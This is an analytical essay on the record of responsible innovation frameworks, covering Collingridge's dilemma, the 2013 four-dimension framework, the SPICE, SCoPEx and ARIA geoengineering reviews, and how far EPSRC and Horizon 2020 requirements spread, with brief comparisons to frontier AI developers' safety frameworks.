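# What the institutional record of responsible innovation frameworks predicts for AI lab governance

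## What do responsible innovation frameworks ask for?

Responsible innovation (RI) is an approach to science and technology in which the people who fund and carry out research consider its purposes and consequences early, and change course when they find reason to. The idea spread in Europe around 2010. Research councils in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway adopted versions of it, as did the European Commission, under the name responsible research and innovation (RRI). Companies that build artificial intelligence have since made similar promises to look for dangers in their models, and to add safeguards or hold back if they find any. Research funders now have more than a decade of experience with what such promises do and don't change.

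### The dilemma of control

The problem behind these frameworks is the dilemma of control, a term from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people need to know what the harms will be and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

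*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908 designers could have altered the car easily, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but changing the car means changing many other technologies that have come to depend on it.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. Mistakes in such decisions show up quickly, do little damage and cost little to undo. Collingridge called this property corrigibility. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that a developer who can't predict the harms can't tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring the air. So developers still need some rough,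 partial forecasting.

RI takes roughly this position. Its advocates want researchers to explore possible futures without claiming to predict them, and to stay able to change course. Genus and Stirling complain that these advocates cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, such as his advice to keep several technical options open. They also find little in RI about power or accountability.

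### From genome ethics to the 2013 framework

In October 1988 James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health, announced that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the share began at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, and that Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The money paid for work on genetic privacy, insurance and discrimination by employers, among other things.

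This did not make the programme independent. In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics, and Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, resigned over what she saw as interference. The group's advisory role had ended by 1997. Europe had started its own version in 1994, partly because many people, according to *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014), saw bioethicists as service providers for the scientists they were supposed to assess.

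Technology assessment, the expert study of a technology's likely effects, is older. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment for 23 years, until 1995. Its founders wanted an early-warning system, but according to Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon (2005), in *The Future of Technology Assessment*, the office largely gave up that part of its work after criticism from Congress. Some members thought long-range studies had little practical value, and many conservatives distrusted forecasting as a prelude to regulation. Meanwhile, practitioners in the Netherlands and Denmark developed constructive technology assessment. Schot and Rip, in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, describe it as a shift from assessing impacts towards widening the design process through early contact with people who would not normally take part.

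Public dialogue came in after the fights over "mad cow" disease and genetically modified (GM) food. Britain held a national debate called "GM Nation?" and published the results in 2003. By then, commercial planting of GM crops was already a real possibility (Gaskell 2004, *Science policy and society*). In *See-through science*, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) argued that the public should be involved much earlier, "upstream", while it still makes sense to ask who will own a technology and what it is for. But Genus and Stirling report the criticism that such exercises stayed marginal because powerful people had made the important commitments elsewhere, often even further upstream.

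A European Commission official introduced responsible research and innovation (RRI) at a Brussels workshop in May 2011, opening the event by asking the delegates to help define it. Few if any of them had heard of it, as Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten recall in *An unfinished journey?* (2021). In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, which drew on the review of a British geoengineering project called SPICE. Most later work on responsible innovation starts from that paper.

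### Products, processes and purposes

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten start from the questions that the public tends to ask about new science. Some are about products, such as how the risks and benefits will be distributed and what we might never find out. Others are about the process, such as who is taking part, who is in control and who takes responsibility if things go wrong. People also ask about purposes, such as why the researchers are doing the work, who gains and what the alternatives are.

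Suppose a university team has a grant to build a skin patch that warns farm workers before they collapse from heat. A product question is whether the patch misses cases. A process question is whether any farm workers helped set the alarm level. The more awkward purpose question is why the team should build a patch at all, when growers could provide shade, water and shorter shifts.

Existing oversight mostly doesn't cover that last question. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, point out that conventional ethical review covers only the conduct of research on people, animals and genetic material. A university committee would check that the volunteers who wear the patch have given consent, but not whether the patch is a good answer to heat. RI's advocates want someone to ask that before the work begins. Genus and Stirling see a risk that, in practice,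 people will put more effort into how to follow a chosen path than into which path to choose.

### The four dimensions

The 2013 framework has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. It suggests techniques for each but does not require projects to use them.

**Anticipation** means asking "what if?" in an organised way. The listed techniques are foresight exercises, technology assessment, horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), scenarios, vision assessment (a critical look at the promises people make for a technology) and "socio-literary techniques", which borrow from storytelling. The patch team might write several scenarios without having to say which will happen. In one, growers push crews up to the alarm level because the patch now shows them where it is. In another, supervisors stop hiring the people whose alarms go off most.

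A team's scenarios still come from its own thinking, so the framework also includes **reflexivity**, which means examining the assumptions and commitments that researchers bring to their work and the limits of what they know. The framework lists several methods for this: training and collaboration across disciplines, social scientists and ethicists working alongside scientists in the laboratory, ethical technology assessment, codes of conduct, and moratoriums. The engineers might notice, or fail to notice, that they have treated heat illness as a measurement problem and assumed that a supervisor who sees a warning will call a break. ORBIT's *The Six Keys of RRI*, a guide for research projects, recommends reflecting in groups because most people find it hard to see their own biases.

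For **inclusion**, which means bringing in people who would normally have no voice in the research, the list is longer:

- consensus conferences, citizens' juries and panels, and focus groups
- deliberative mapping and deliberative polling, which record people's views after they have had time to learn and argue
- science shops, which take on research questions from community groups
- lay members on expert bodies
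- user-centred design and open innovation

If the team counts only its customers, the growers, as users, it will fail to consult the people who will wear the patch.

"Developing a framework for responsible innovation" defines **responsiveness** as a "capacity to change shape or direction" as values and circumstances change, and Genus and Stirling recognise Collingridge's corrigibility in it. Suppose the workers tell the team they'll wear the patch only if the reading never leaves their arm. A responsive team redesigns the patch to buzz and transmit nothing, even though the growers wanted a dashboard. If it can't do that, it may have to drop the project.

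Techniques for responsiveness range from the work of a single team to national policy. Value-sensitive design builds concerns such as privacy into the technology. Niche management means trying a technology in a protected setting first. Other techniques include regulation, standards, open access, moratoriums, alternative intellectual property rules and research programmes built around "grand challenges". Another is the stage gate, a fixed point at which a project must meet stated criteria before it may continue. For example, a funder could withhold money for the patch's field trial until the team shows what it changed after talking to the workers. Without some technique like these, the other three dimensions can produce scenarios and workshop notes without changing the plan for the patch.

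### Two definitions, and two ways to turn them into policy

René von Schomberg, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, circulated the best-known European definition in 2011. It describes RRI as an open, two-way process in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive to each other". Together they consider whether an innovation, including the products that reach the market, is ethically acceptable, sustainable and good for society. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten define RI more briefly as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in ...".

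Von Schomberg sets out the tests an innovation should meet and draws the values behind them from the European Union's founding texts. Those values include economic growth, competitiveness and environmental quality, and Owen and colleagues (2012) observe that such aims can directly oppose one another. The 2013 definition sets no tests, doesn't mention the market, and leaves people to work out the values as they go. Zwart and colleagues argue that RRI's real novelty was its emphasis on economic impact, since earlier programmes had already been interactive and forward-looking. The British version has since adopted some of that emphasis. *Responsible innovation*, a July 2026 statement from UKRI, the UK's umbrella body for research funding, includes fewer barriers to "dissemination, adoption and diffusion" among the aims. A grants officer could not tell from any of these definitions whether the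 patch team had complied.

By 2014 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) had adopted the four dimensions as a list of verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage, act (AREA). "Act" means using the other three to influence the direction of the research. EPSRC expects the researchers it funds to do all four, but it does not prescribe how, and it accepts that in some research detailed consideration may be "premature or even unwarranted". EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* says there is no "prescriptive overarching checklist".

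The European Commission implemented RRI through six policy "keys": ethics, science education, gender equality, open access, public engagement and governance. ORBIT suggests reading AREA as the "how" of RRI and the keys as the "what". That reading is generous, because the keys matched lines of work in a Commission programme that existed before RRI did, as Owen and colleagues explain in their 2021 retrospective. Officials then dropped governance, leaving five keys, because they found it too hard to put into the work programme. Owen and colleagues grant that the keys were recognisable to researchers and measurable, and that problems such as gender inequality in science matter.

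The patch team could satisfy the five keys by publishing in open-access journals, recruiting women as engineers and test wearers, visiting a school, passing its ethics check and holding a public event. These are all worth doing, but they could leave the patch unchanged. AREA is harder to satisfy without changing the patch, since its last step is a change of direction. It is also much harder to check, and much depends on the team's own judgement of whether it has done enough.

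### When has a requirement worked?

Ethics review here means that someone other than the proposers examines a project or product for its effects on people and society. The definition is broad so that laboratories can be compared with companies. A review can be serious, or it can be box-ticking, which means meeting the form of a requirement in a way that could not have changed any decision. For example, the patch team writes its paragraph on social impact after it has settled the design, and nobody with power over the grant reads it. Decoupling occurs when an organisation formally adopts a policy but makes its daily decisions as before. A university can have a sincere RI policy and a trained officer to run it, and still promote people purely on papers and grant income.

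The same questions arise for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. These policies rely heavily on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. One such level might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. This looks a lot like a stage gate, but the developer has much more control. A research council is outside the project and controls its funding, whereas a developer has usually written its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

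For both funders and companies, evidence that a requirement had an effect is a decision it changed, such as a decision to stop, delay, redesign or refuse to fund a project. Policies, training sessions and workshop attendance don't count by themselves. Neither do scientists' reports that they now think differently, unless the new thinking affected a decision about the work.

This standard is demanding and will miss some effects. A researcher who expects a reviewer to object may drop an idea without leaving any record. Slow changes in a profession are also hard to detect. Owen and colleagues name the community that grew up around RRI as perhaps one of its most enduring legacies, but its effect on any particular decision may be impossible to show. A reviewer's approval of every proposal doesn't prove that the review is ineffective, because the proposals may have been sound. In that case it helps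 to know whether the reviewer could have rejected them and whether the plans were still open to change when they arrived.

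## What happened when a project had to pass a responsible innovation review?

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was the project whose review fed into the 2013 framework. Three UK research councils, including EPSRC, funded it in 2010. It studied geoengineering, which is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to reduce global warming. Its scientists wanted to know whether reflective particles in the stratosphere could cool the Earth by sending some sunlight back into space, and how to get the particles there.

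Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned one outdoor test. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) describes a plan to float a tethered helium balloon a kilometre up with a hose attached and pump a few dozen litres of water to the top. The water would come out as mist and evaporate before it reached the ground. The test would use no reflective particles. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose behaved because a far larger version might one day carry such particles.

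### The stage gate

The universities' ethics procedures passed the balloon test with little or no comment. It involved no human volunteers or animals, and Stilgoe reports that the scientists, their universities and outside observers agreed it was not particularly risky. But the researchers called it "the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK", and people objected to the geoengineering rather than the water. Stilgoe compares this with GM crops in France, where scientists ran thousands of field trials in the decade up to 1996 and hardly anyone took an interest. Over the next decade, activists destroyed trials, and the argument was less about health and environmental risks than about the future of farming.

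EPSRC made the balloon flight conditional on a stage gate. An independent panel of atmospheric scientists, engineers and social scientists, with an adviser to an environmental NGO, judged the plan against five criteria:

1. The test was safe, and the team had identified and managed the main risks.
2. It complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
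4. The team had described the technology's future uses and impacts, and had a way to review them as new information came in.
5. The team had a way to find out what the public and other interested groups thought of those uses and impacts.

In June 2011 the panel passed SPICE on the first two criteria, which are all that an ordinary safety review would have covered, and sent the team back to do more work on the other three. In September the scientists announced the test publicly. Later that month EPSRC postponed it, saying the team had not done enough to communicate with the public or discuss the impacts. More than 50 NGOs signed a letter opposing the test.

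Researchers also held discussions with the public about the balloon and the technology behind it. Almost all participants were willing to let the balloon fly, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. If the panel had asked only about the test, it would have missed most of their concerns.

While the team was working on its answer to one of the outstanding criteria, a patent application came to light that named Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the project. At least one member of the publicly funded team might therefore profit from a technology it was supposed to be assessing. In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, citing concerns about intellectual property and the governance of geoengineering, for which there were no agreed rules. The rest of the project carried on.

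### How much did the review cause?

The strongest claim for the review is in *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a statement a university submitted to the REF, the exercise that helps set British universities' research funding. The statement credits the framework with "resulting in the withdrawal of the trial". The 2013 paper more cautiously describes the cancellation as the team's own decision.

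The postponement and the cancellation probably had different causes. By June 2011 the universities had cleared the test and the panel had found it safe and legal, so the usual rules would have allowed it. The panel raised its objections about three months before the public announcement and the NGO letter, so it wasn't simply giving in to a campaign.

NGO pressure may still have affected what EPSRC did next. The scientists announced the balloon test when three of the five criteria were still open, which suggests that they expected to fly it fairly soon. Without a public row, EPSRC might have postponed the flight anyway, or the team might have supplied some extra paperwork and flown on schedule.

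The review played a smaller part in the cancellation. The panel had asked for more work, and the team could have come back with it. But in the meantime the patent application was discovered, which the panel had not known about. It surfaced because the panel had sent the team back with questions, so the review deserves some credit for the discovery. However, patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, and a hostile NGO might have found this one without the review, though possibly after the flight. The lack of rules for geoengineering tests was a problem before the panel met and remained one afterwards.

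So the review probably caused most of the delay, and the delay gave other objections time to take effect. Without the patent application, the team might well have satisfied the panel and flown the balloon a year late.

Two of the 2013 paper's three authors, Owen and Macnaghten, had designed the review or chaired its panel, so the fullest account of the case comes from people with a stake in it. They do admit that the review was limited in an important way, because it came after the research councils had funded SPICE and nobody asked the panel whether the research should happen at all. The panel could press the team to explain the purpose of the work, but the funders had already accepted that purpose.

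### Harvard's SCoPEx

The next well-known attempt was the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) at Harvard, in which David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to release a small plume of particles in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. *An Update on SCoPEx*, by Shaw and Stock, reports that Harvard set up an external advisory committee in 2019. DSG, a non-profit whose founder sat on the committee, describes its job as advising the university and the researchers on "if and under what conditions" SCoPEx could go ahead. The committee's question was wider than the SPICE panel's because it included whether the experiment should go ahead at all.

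Unlike the SPICE panel, the SCoPEx advisory committee had no criteria to apply. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that it had to design its review from scratch. The members eventually settled on a financial review, a scientific review, a legal review and "societal engagement", meaning discussion with the people the experiment might concern. By then the project had existed, at least as an idea, for several years, so the members could no longer influence the early decisions. Outsiders accused Harvard of creating the committee to justify an experiment it had already chosen. The members also disagreed with the researchers about who should organise the engagement.

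The first real test came in 2021, when the researchers planned to try out their balloon platform in Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people, objected, and the committee advised the researchers to suspend the flight until it had heard from people in Sweden. Neither the consultation nor the flight took place.

The flight was stopped, in a sense, but it's hard to credit that mainly to the committee. Bedsworth attributes the cancellation to the Saami Council's opposition. The committee turned that opposition into formal advice, but nobody then carried out the step that could have settled the matter either way.

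In the second half of 2023 the researchers said they intended to suspend SCoPEx, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024. Keutsch told journalists it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", Scientific American reported. In *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, Harvey (2024) blames opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents for the failure to hold field tests. These explanations are compatible, since years without a flight would make other research more attractive.

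The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended in its closing statement, among other things, that Harvard identify "clear criteria and decision points" for any launch. The SPICE panel had worked with criteria and decision points from the start. Members of the SCoPEx committee later argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that standard or centralised rules, set in advance, could reduce the tensions they had faced.

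The Swedish episode may also have made researchers more secretive. Bedsworth quotes one of the project's leaders, who learned that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Bedsworth worries that others will draw the same conclusion, particularly after elected officials in Alameda, California, ordered a team to stop spraying salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier. Bedsworth thinks both experiments were well designed and blames the Alameda decision partly on the lack of an open review process.

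A review can only stop people who submit to it. If it mostly delays careful researchers, it could leave the field to less careful ones. In 2022, a decade after SPICE cancelled a test with water, a small British project called SATAN sent up a balloon carrying sulphur dioxide without announcing it beforehand. Bedsworth proposes making governance predictable, so that researchers know what they have to do and can expect a decision.

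### ARIA's outdoor experiments

Britain has since tried something close to that. In spring 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, announced 22 teams for a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* lists five outdoor experiments. One team is thickening Arctic sea ice, and two want to spray seawater to brighten clouds. Another plans to electrically charge fog, and the last will send milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere in a container, expose it to the conditions there, and bring it back.

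Several people from the earlier cases are involved in the ARIA programme. According to Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, now has ARIA funding for drones that fly through volcanic eruptions. Hugh Hunt co-wrote *Marine Cloud Brightening in a complex world* (Harrison, Lemckert and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to the programme. Jack Stilgoe and Shuchi Talati sit on the programme's Oversight Committee, and Talati was also on Harvard's.

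ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets out the rules for outdoor experiments. An experiment's effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Teams have to consult local people before settling the design, and ARIA puts an experiment on hold if local support is insufficient. An independent environmental and legal assessment follows. The Oversight Committee then reviews the plan and can recommend approval, changes or refusal, but ARIA's chief executive decides. ARIA publishes the committee's letter and the chief executive's reply before the experiment begins, and must explain any difference between them. Committee members may criticise the decision in public.

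ARIA also addresses the patent problem. Every team has signed a pledge to publish its experimental data and to let anyone use its patents for research for free. The free licence doesn't cover commercial use, so a team member could still make money from a patent but could not use it to stop other researchers from checking the work.

ARIA set up the committee in late 2024, before it announced the teams, which was earlier in the process than in SPICE or SCoPEx. But ARIA had already chosen to run a programme that might include outdoor experiments, and the committee decides only whether to approve each experiment.

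### The sea-ice decision

The first experiment to reach the committee was the Arctic one, in Nunavut in northern Canada. The researchers pump seawater up from below the ice and let it spread over the surface, where winter air freezes it quickly. ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASI)* lists a grant of £9.9 million over 42 months. The University of Cambridge leads the project, and two private companies, Real Ice and Arctic Reflections, do the work on the ice.

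On 9 December 2025 the ARIA Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval, provided that ARIA confirmed the project had met all legal requirements, including Indigenous rights, and that the teams kept consulting local communities. Both companies say publicly that they want to save or restore Arctic sea ice, and Real Ice says it wants to "prove and scale" its methods. The committee thought that a small test by companies with such plans might concern Inuit well beyond the two villages involved, an issue the local permits did not cover. It asked ARIA to make its best effort to get consent from two larger bodies, the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, and suggested that ARIA could consider postponing if they had not consented by the start date.

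This closely resembles the SPICE panel's concern about future uses, but the result was different. Nine days later, in ARIA's (2025) reply, chief executive Ilan Gur approved the money. Gur ordered an independent legal assessment and told staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult the two Inuit bodies before work began. But Gur judged the consent of the two local communities sufficient and said consent from the larger bodies was something to build "over time". The reply did not take up the idea of postponing. Real Ice was due to start in mid-January.

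A Canadian law firm carried out the legal assessment and found that the project had all the permits it needed for the 2026 season, ARIA reported in answer to an information request. The committee worked from documents that ARIA and the teams supplied and from a conversation with the teams. It wrote that it trusted the information to be complete and true.

One design change is on record, and it happened before the committee wrote its letter. In September 2025 Arctic Reflections consulted people in the village of Qikiqtarjuaq, then moved its site on the advice of Elders and the local hunters' organisation to avoid disturbing seals' birthing areas. That meets the standard of a changed decision, but it's less clear that ARIA's system caused it, because Nunavut's research licence also requires wide consultation. The committee's letter added records, conversations and a legal check, but didn't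 change the experiment's size, place or date.

The review was not necessarily box-ticking, since the plan may have been good. The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, found people in Cambridge Bay, the other village, largely supportive. A Real Ice representative quoted in Mongabay's *In the Canadian Arctic an experiment aims to stabilize thinning sea ice* (2026) said the treated ice there was 50 centimetres thicker than the ice around it by the start of the melt season. Still, the committee wrote only about five weeks before the pumps were due to start. By then the teams had their sites and had spent months or years on local consultation, so a recommendation to postpone would have been awkward to make and easy to resist.

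ETC Group, an NGO that had campaigned against SPICE, argues in Geoengineering Monitor's *ARIA* (2026) that the programme's outdoor experiments contravene international moratoria. ARIA maintains that they comply with national and international law. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use climate cooling or who would control it, a gap that troubled the SPICE team in 2012.

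In April 2026, Symes reported that three of the five outdoor teams were still considering sites and that no British site had been confirmed. The fog experiment could take place in winter 2027, and the British seawater spraying no earlier than 2028. Local people in Britain may be less welcoming than those in Cambridge Bay, which would be a harder test of whether ARIA puts unpopular experiments on hold.

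### Where the power to stop work came from

The people who held up these experiments controlled something the researchers needed. EPSRC decided whether the SPICE test could go ahead and had made the panel's review a condition. Alameda's officials could order the spraying to stop. Harvard's committee could only advise, and its advice had the most influence when the researchers needed to launch from a country where people objected. ARIA's committee can't withhold funding either. It can embarrass a chief executive who ignores it, because both sides' letters are public, but that is a weaker power.

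The scope of the review also mattered. If EPSRC had limited the SPICE panel to safety and legal compliance, the panel would have approved the balloon test. The other three criteria gave it grounds to send back a harmless test because of what the test might lead to. ARIA's committee had similar grounds, but used them to attach advice to an approval. EPSRC's later policy for all its researchers kept the broad questions but did not require projects to pass a review.

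Outdoor experiments are also unusually easy to delay. A reviewer can stop a balloon before its launch date without having to undo anything. The SPICE team could continue its modelling in the meantime, and no customers were waiting for the result. An AI company that promises to pause a dangerous model is agreeing to delay its main product while its competitors continue.

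## How far did the requirements spread through publicly funded research?

In the autumn of 2013, more than a year after the SPICE team cancelled its balloon test, EPSRC published its AREA policy for all the researchers it funded. In 2014 the European Commission made RRI a "cross-cutting issue" in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, so every part of the programme's budget of almost €80 billion was supposed to take it up. Both policies relied on ordinary funding procedures, such as calls for applications and the criteria reviewers use to rank them, rather than on a special panel like the one SPICE had.

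### EPSRC's funding calls

Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, measured how far EPSRC's policy reached applicants. They searched its 299 calls for proposals from 2013 to early 2017 for the terms "responsible innovation", "responsible research and innovation" and "AREA framework". At least one term appeared in 58 calls (19%). The share rose from 5% in 2013 to about a third from 2015 onwards.

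As more calls mentioned responsible innovation (RI), their wording became weaker. In 2013 and 2014 only 11 calls mentioned RI, and these tended to ask for something definite. In 2015 EPSRC staff added a short paragraph about the framework to the standard text at the end of their calls, and this soon became the usual way of mentioning it. Of the 58 calls, 59% only pointed applicants to the framework. Another 19% asked them to "consider" it or "adhere" to it without explaining what that would involve. About ten calls asked applicants to build RI activities into their projects, and two explicitly linked RI to the evaluation of proposals.

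| EPSRC calls, 2013 to early 2017 | Number | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 299 | 100% |
| Mentioned RI at all | 58 | 19% |
| Asked for RI activities in the project | about 10 | 3% |
| Linked RI to the evaluation of proposals | 2 | under 1% |

If the heat-patch team had picked one of these calls at random, it would have had about a four in five chance of reading nothing about RI, and a 1 in 150 chance of finding a call that tied RI to the team's prospects of getting the money. Measured by money instead of number of calls, RI would have reached a little further, because two of the calls that asked for RI activities were for very large investments, the national quantum technology hubs and the centres that train PhD students.

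EPSRC's RI policy covered all researchers, but one EPSRC employee said that staff put RI only into calls on "topics of a sensitive nature" and left it as guidance on the website for everyone else.

### What applicants wrote

Owen and colleagues also searched every proposal that EPSRC received between April 2009 and February 2017. Proposals that mentioned RI made up 0.8% of the total in 2013–14, 0.2% in 2014–15 and 1.2% in 2015–16. They seem to have become rarer again the following year. In EPSRC's standard grants, for which researchers choose their own topics and can apply at any time, only eight proposals in eight years mentioned RI. EPSRC funded two of them.

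The funded projects with an RI element were concentrated in a few areas. Quantum technology accounted for 47% of their value, doctoral centres for 25% and synthetic biology for 9%. These were mostly areas where the calls had required or strongly encouraged RI, and almost no researchers wrote about it unprompted.

A keyword search would miss a team that redesigned a device after talking to patients but never used the term "responsible innovation". It would also count a team as a success if it pasted the AREA acronym into its proposal and then forgot about it. Owen and colleagues acknowledge that universities may do a good deal of relevant work under other names, and they cite a review of such practices which found that most covered only one of the four dimensions. They could not tell from the data what the funded projects had done.

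The figures therefore probably understate how many engineers talked to the public or worried about consequences. But many of them would have done so without the policy, since British funders had encouraged public engagement for years. The keyword count is a better measure of whether applicants thought EPSRC wanted to read about RI, and evidently most did not.

Owen and Macnaghten, who wrote the study with two others, had helped design the framework. They had good reason to hope it had spread, which makes their disappointing figures easier to believe. I am more cautious about their recommendation that funders and national research assessments demand more RI, because people who have worked for years on an idea tend to blame its poor results on weak enforcement.

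### Doctoral training

EPSRC had more success when it changed its funding conditions. In 2013 it invited universities to bid for centres for doctoral training, where groups of PhD students take courses alongside their research, and it later funded 115. It encouraged the centres to teach RI and suggested that they bring in social scientists and ethicists, but it left RI out of the criteria for choosing between bids.

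In December 2016 a mid-term review asked every centre how it helped students to reflect on the wider ethical issues around their work, and gave RI training as an example. Some activity related to ethics was described by 91% of the centres, and 60% reported specific ethics training. Only 3.5%, or about four centres, reported RI training in line with AREA. A further 13% mentioned RI vaguely or as something they hoped to do. One of these had no formal training but planned to join a reading group elsewhere in its university.

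The centres had only 100 words to answer, so some may have described a suitable course simply as "ethics". But the question named RI, and a centre that taught it had good reason to tell its funder. The most likely explanation for the gap between 91% and 3.5% is that most centres reported ethics teaching that drew little on the framework. Students may not have lost much, since a good ethics course could easily be more useful than a poor course on AREA, but the review did not test what anyone had learned.

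Owen and colleagues gave EPSRC an internal report on their findings in April 2018. In that year's call for new centres, EPSRC required RI training in line with AREA for every PhD student, with extra training in some priority areas. Bidders had to show that they had committed resources to this training. On paper, coverage rose from about four of 115 centres to all 75 that EPSRC funded in early 2019.

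The study ended too soon to measure the results, though its authors saw "considerable potential" in the early signs. The change shows how quickly a funder can spread a practice by making it a condition of a grant. Whether the training matters depends on what the students do afterwards, such as redesigning or dropping a project because of it.

### Careers, reviewers and champions

To find out why so few researchers had taken up RI, Owen and colleagues interviewed 11 EPSRC staff and 13 academics, and held a workshop and two focus groups. All 13 academics had direct experience of RI, so they were well placed to describe the obstacles but were not a representative sample of British physicists and engineers.

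Many interviewees talked about careers. Universities judged researchers on publications and grants, which the national research assessment also rewarded. Spending time on RI left less time for that work, which was a particular risk for people without a permanent job. Yet interviewees also found that PhD students and junior researchers, who could least risk spending time on RI, were the most willing to discuss the politics and ethics of their work.

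Peer review gave applicants little reason to try harder, because a glib answer about RI might have done as well as a thoughtful one. An EPSRC interviewee said that research quality always came first and that RI was usually a small part of some other criterion. Staff were unlikely to send a proposal to a social scientist "for such a small element". Others complained that reviewers did not seriously question what applicants wrote about the benefits of their research.

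Money was short too, including inside EPSRC. Public engagement had once received dedicated national funding, but RI received little outside a few favoured fields. Some researchers liked the idea but had no one to help them with it. One interviewee recalled sympathetic scientists who "just couldn't imagine who to engage and how to do it". Others treated RI as another name for research integrity or laboratory safety, or left it to a social scientist on the project. A few saw it as political interference in science.

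Where RI did take hold, it often depended on one or two people. An interviewee said it "literally fell apart" at one organisation when the senior leader who had supported it left. Another thought RI's strong position in EPSRC's computing portfolio would be in danger if the portfolio's head left.

EPSRC's own emphasis on RI varied in a similar way. The advisory group that had helped to bring RI into the organisation no longer existed by early 2018, and the plan for 2016 to 2019 mentioned RI once, briefly. The next plan, in 2019, referred to RI throughout and listed specific actions, although the 2013 policy had not changed in the meantime.

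### Horizon 2020

The European Commission had stronger tools. The law that set up Horizon 2020 included RRI, which also had its own programme, Science with and for Society, with a budget of €462 million. That was only about 0.6% of Horizon 2020's total budget. RRI could affect the rest only if officials in charge of food, security or nuclear research wrote it into their own funding calls and criteria.

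NewHoRRIzon, an EU-funded project, studied whether the requirements had spread through Horizon 2020, covering all 19 of its programme lines. *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values*, by project researchers Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues, draws on official documents at every level, from broad strategy to the criteria for judging proposals, as well as interviews with 257 people and a keyword search of the stated objectives of 13,644 projects. The search used 10 to 12 keywords for each of the Commission's six keys.

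RRI was prominent in the strategy papers, less so in the calls and largely absent from the evaluation criteria. Novitzky and colleagues concluded that applicants had little consistent incentive to treat it as relevant. They also cited an earlier survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 funding, most of whom were not familiar with the concept at all.

The keyword search has the same weakness as EPSRC's. It also relies on project objectives, which applicants write before the work starts, so it can't show whether a team later changed course. The finding about evaluation criteria is more solid because it comes from reading the criteria. The study was also a snapshot of an unfinished programme and could not establish causes. The study was part of a project that existed to promote RRI, and it still calls the progress "nontrivial".

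Braun, Bernstein and colleagues (2018) point out in *Responsible Research and Innovation in H2020*, an early briefing from the same project, that the general criteria for 2018 to 2020 asked reviewers to consider the use of stakeholders' knowledge "where relevant". However, the officials running each programme line could delete this wording, and often seemed to do so.

### Eight programmes compared

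Fields differed widely, which the averages do not show. *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues, 2022) looked more closely at eight of the 19 programme lines, using documents and 112 interviews. Like the first study, it came out of NewHoRRIzon, so it adds detail but does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

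| How far RRI reached | Programme lines | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| No level | European Research Council; Euratom (nuclear research) | €13.0bn; €1.6bn |
| Some aspects in projects only | Industrial technologies | €13.0bn |
| Programme text only | Widening participation | €0.9bn |
| Programme text, calls and projects | Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships; climate and environment; security | €6.1bn; €3.0bn; €1.7bn |
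| All of these and the evaluation criteria | Food and agriculture | €3.7bn |

The table follows the paper's detailed results, which show one full success. The paper's conclusion also counts the climate and environment line as a full success. Based on the detailed results, the only line with RRI in its evaluation criteria had about 9% of the eight lines' combined budget, while the three lines with no RRI in their programme texts or calls had nearly two-thirds.

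The European Research Council, which funds basic research, chose projects on scientific excellence alone. Some of the people who coached its applicants thought RRI would dilute this principle. One interviewee complained that it would take up space in an application better used to show how good the science was, which was a sensible objection given how the council chose projects.

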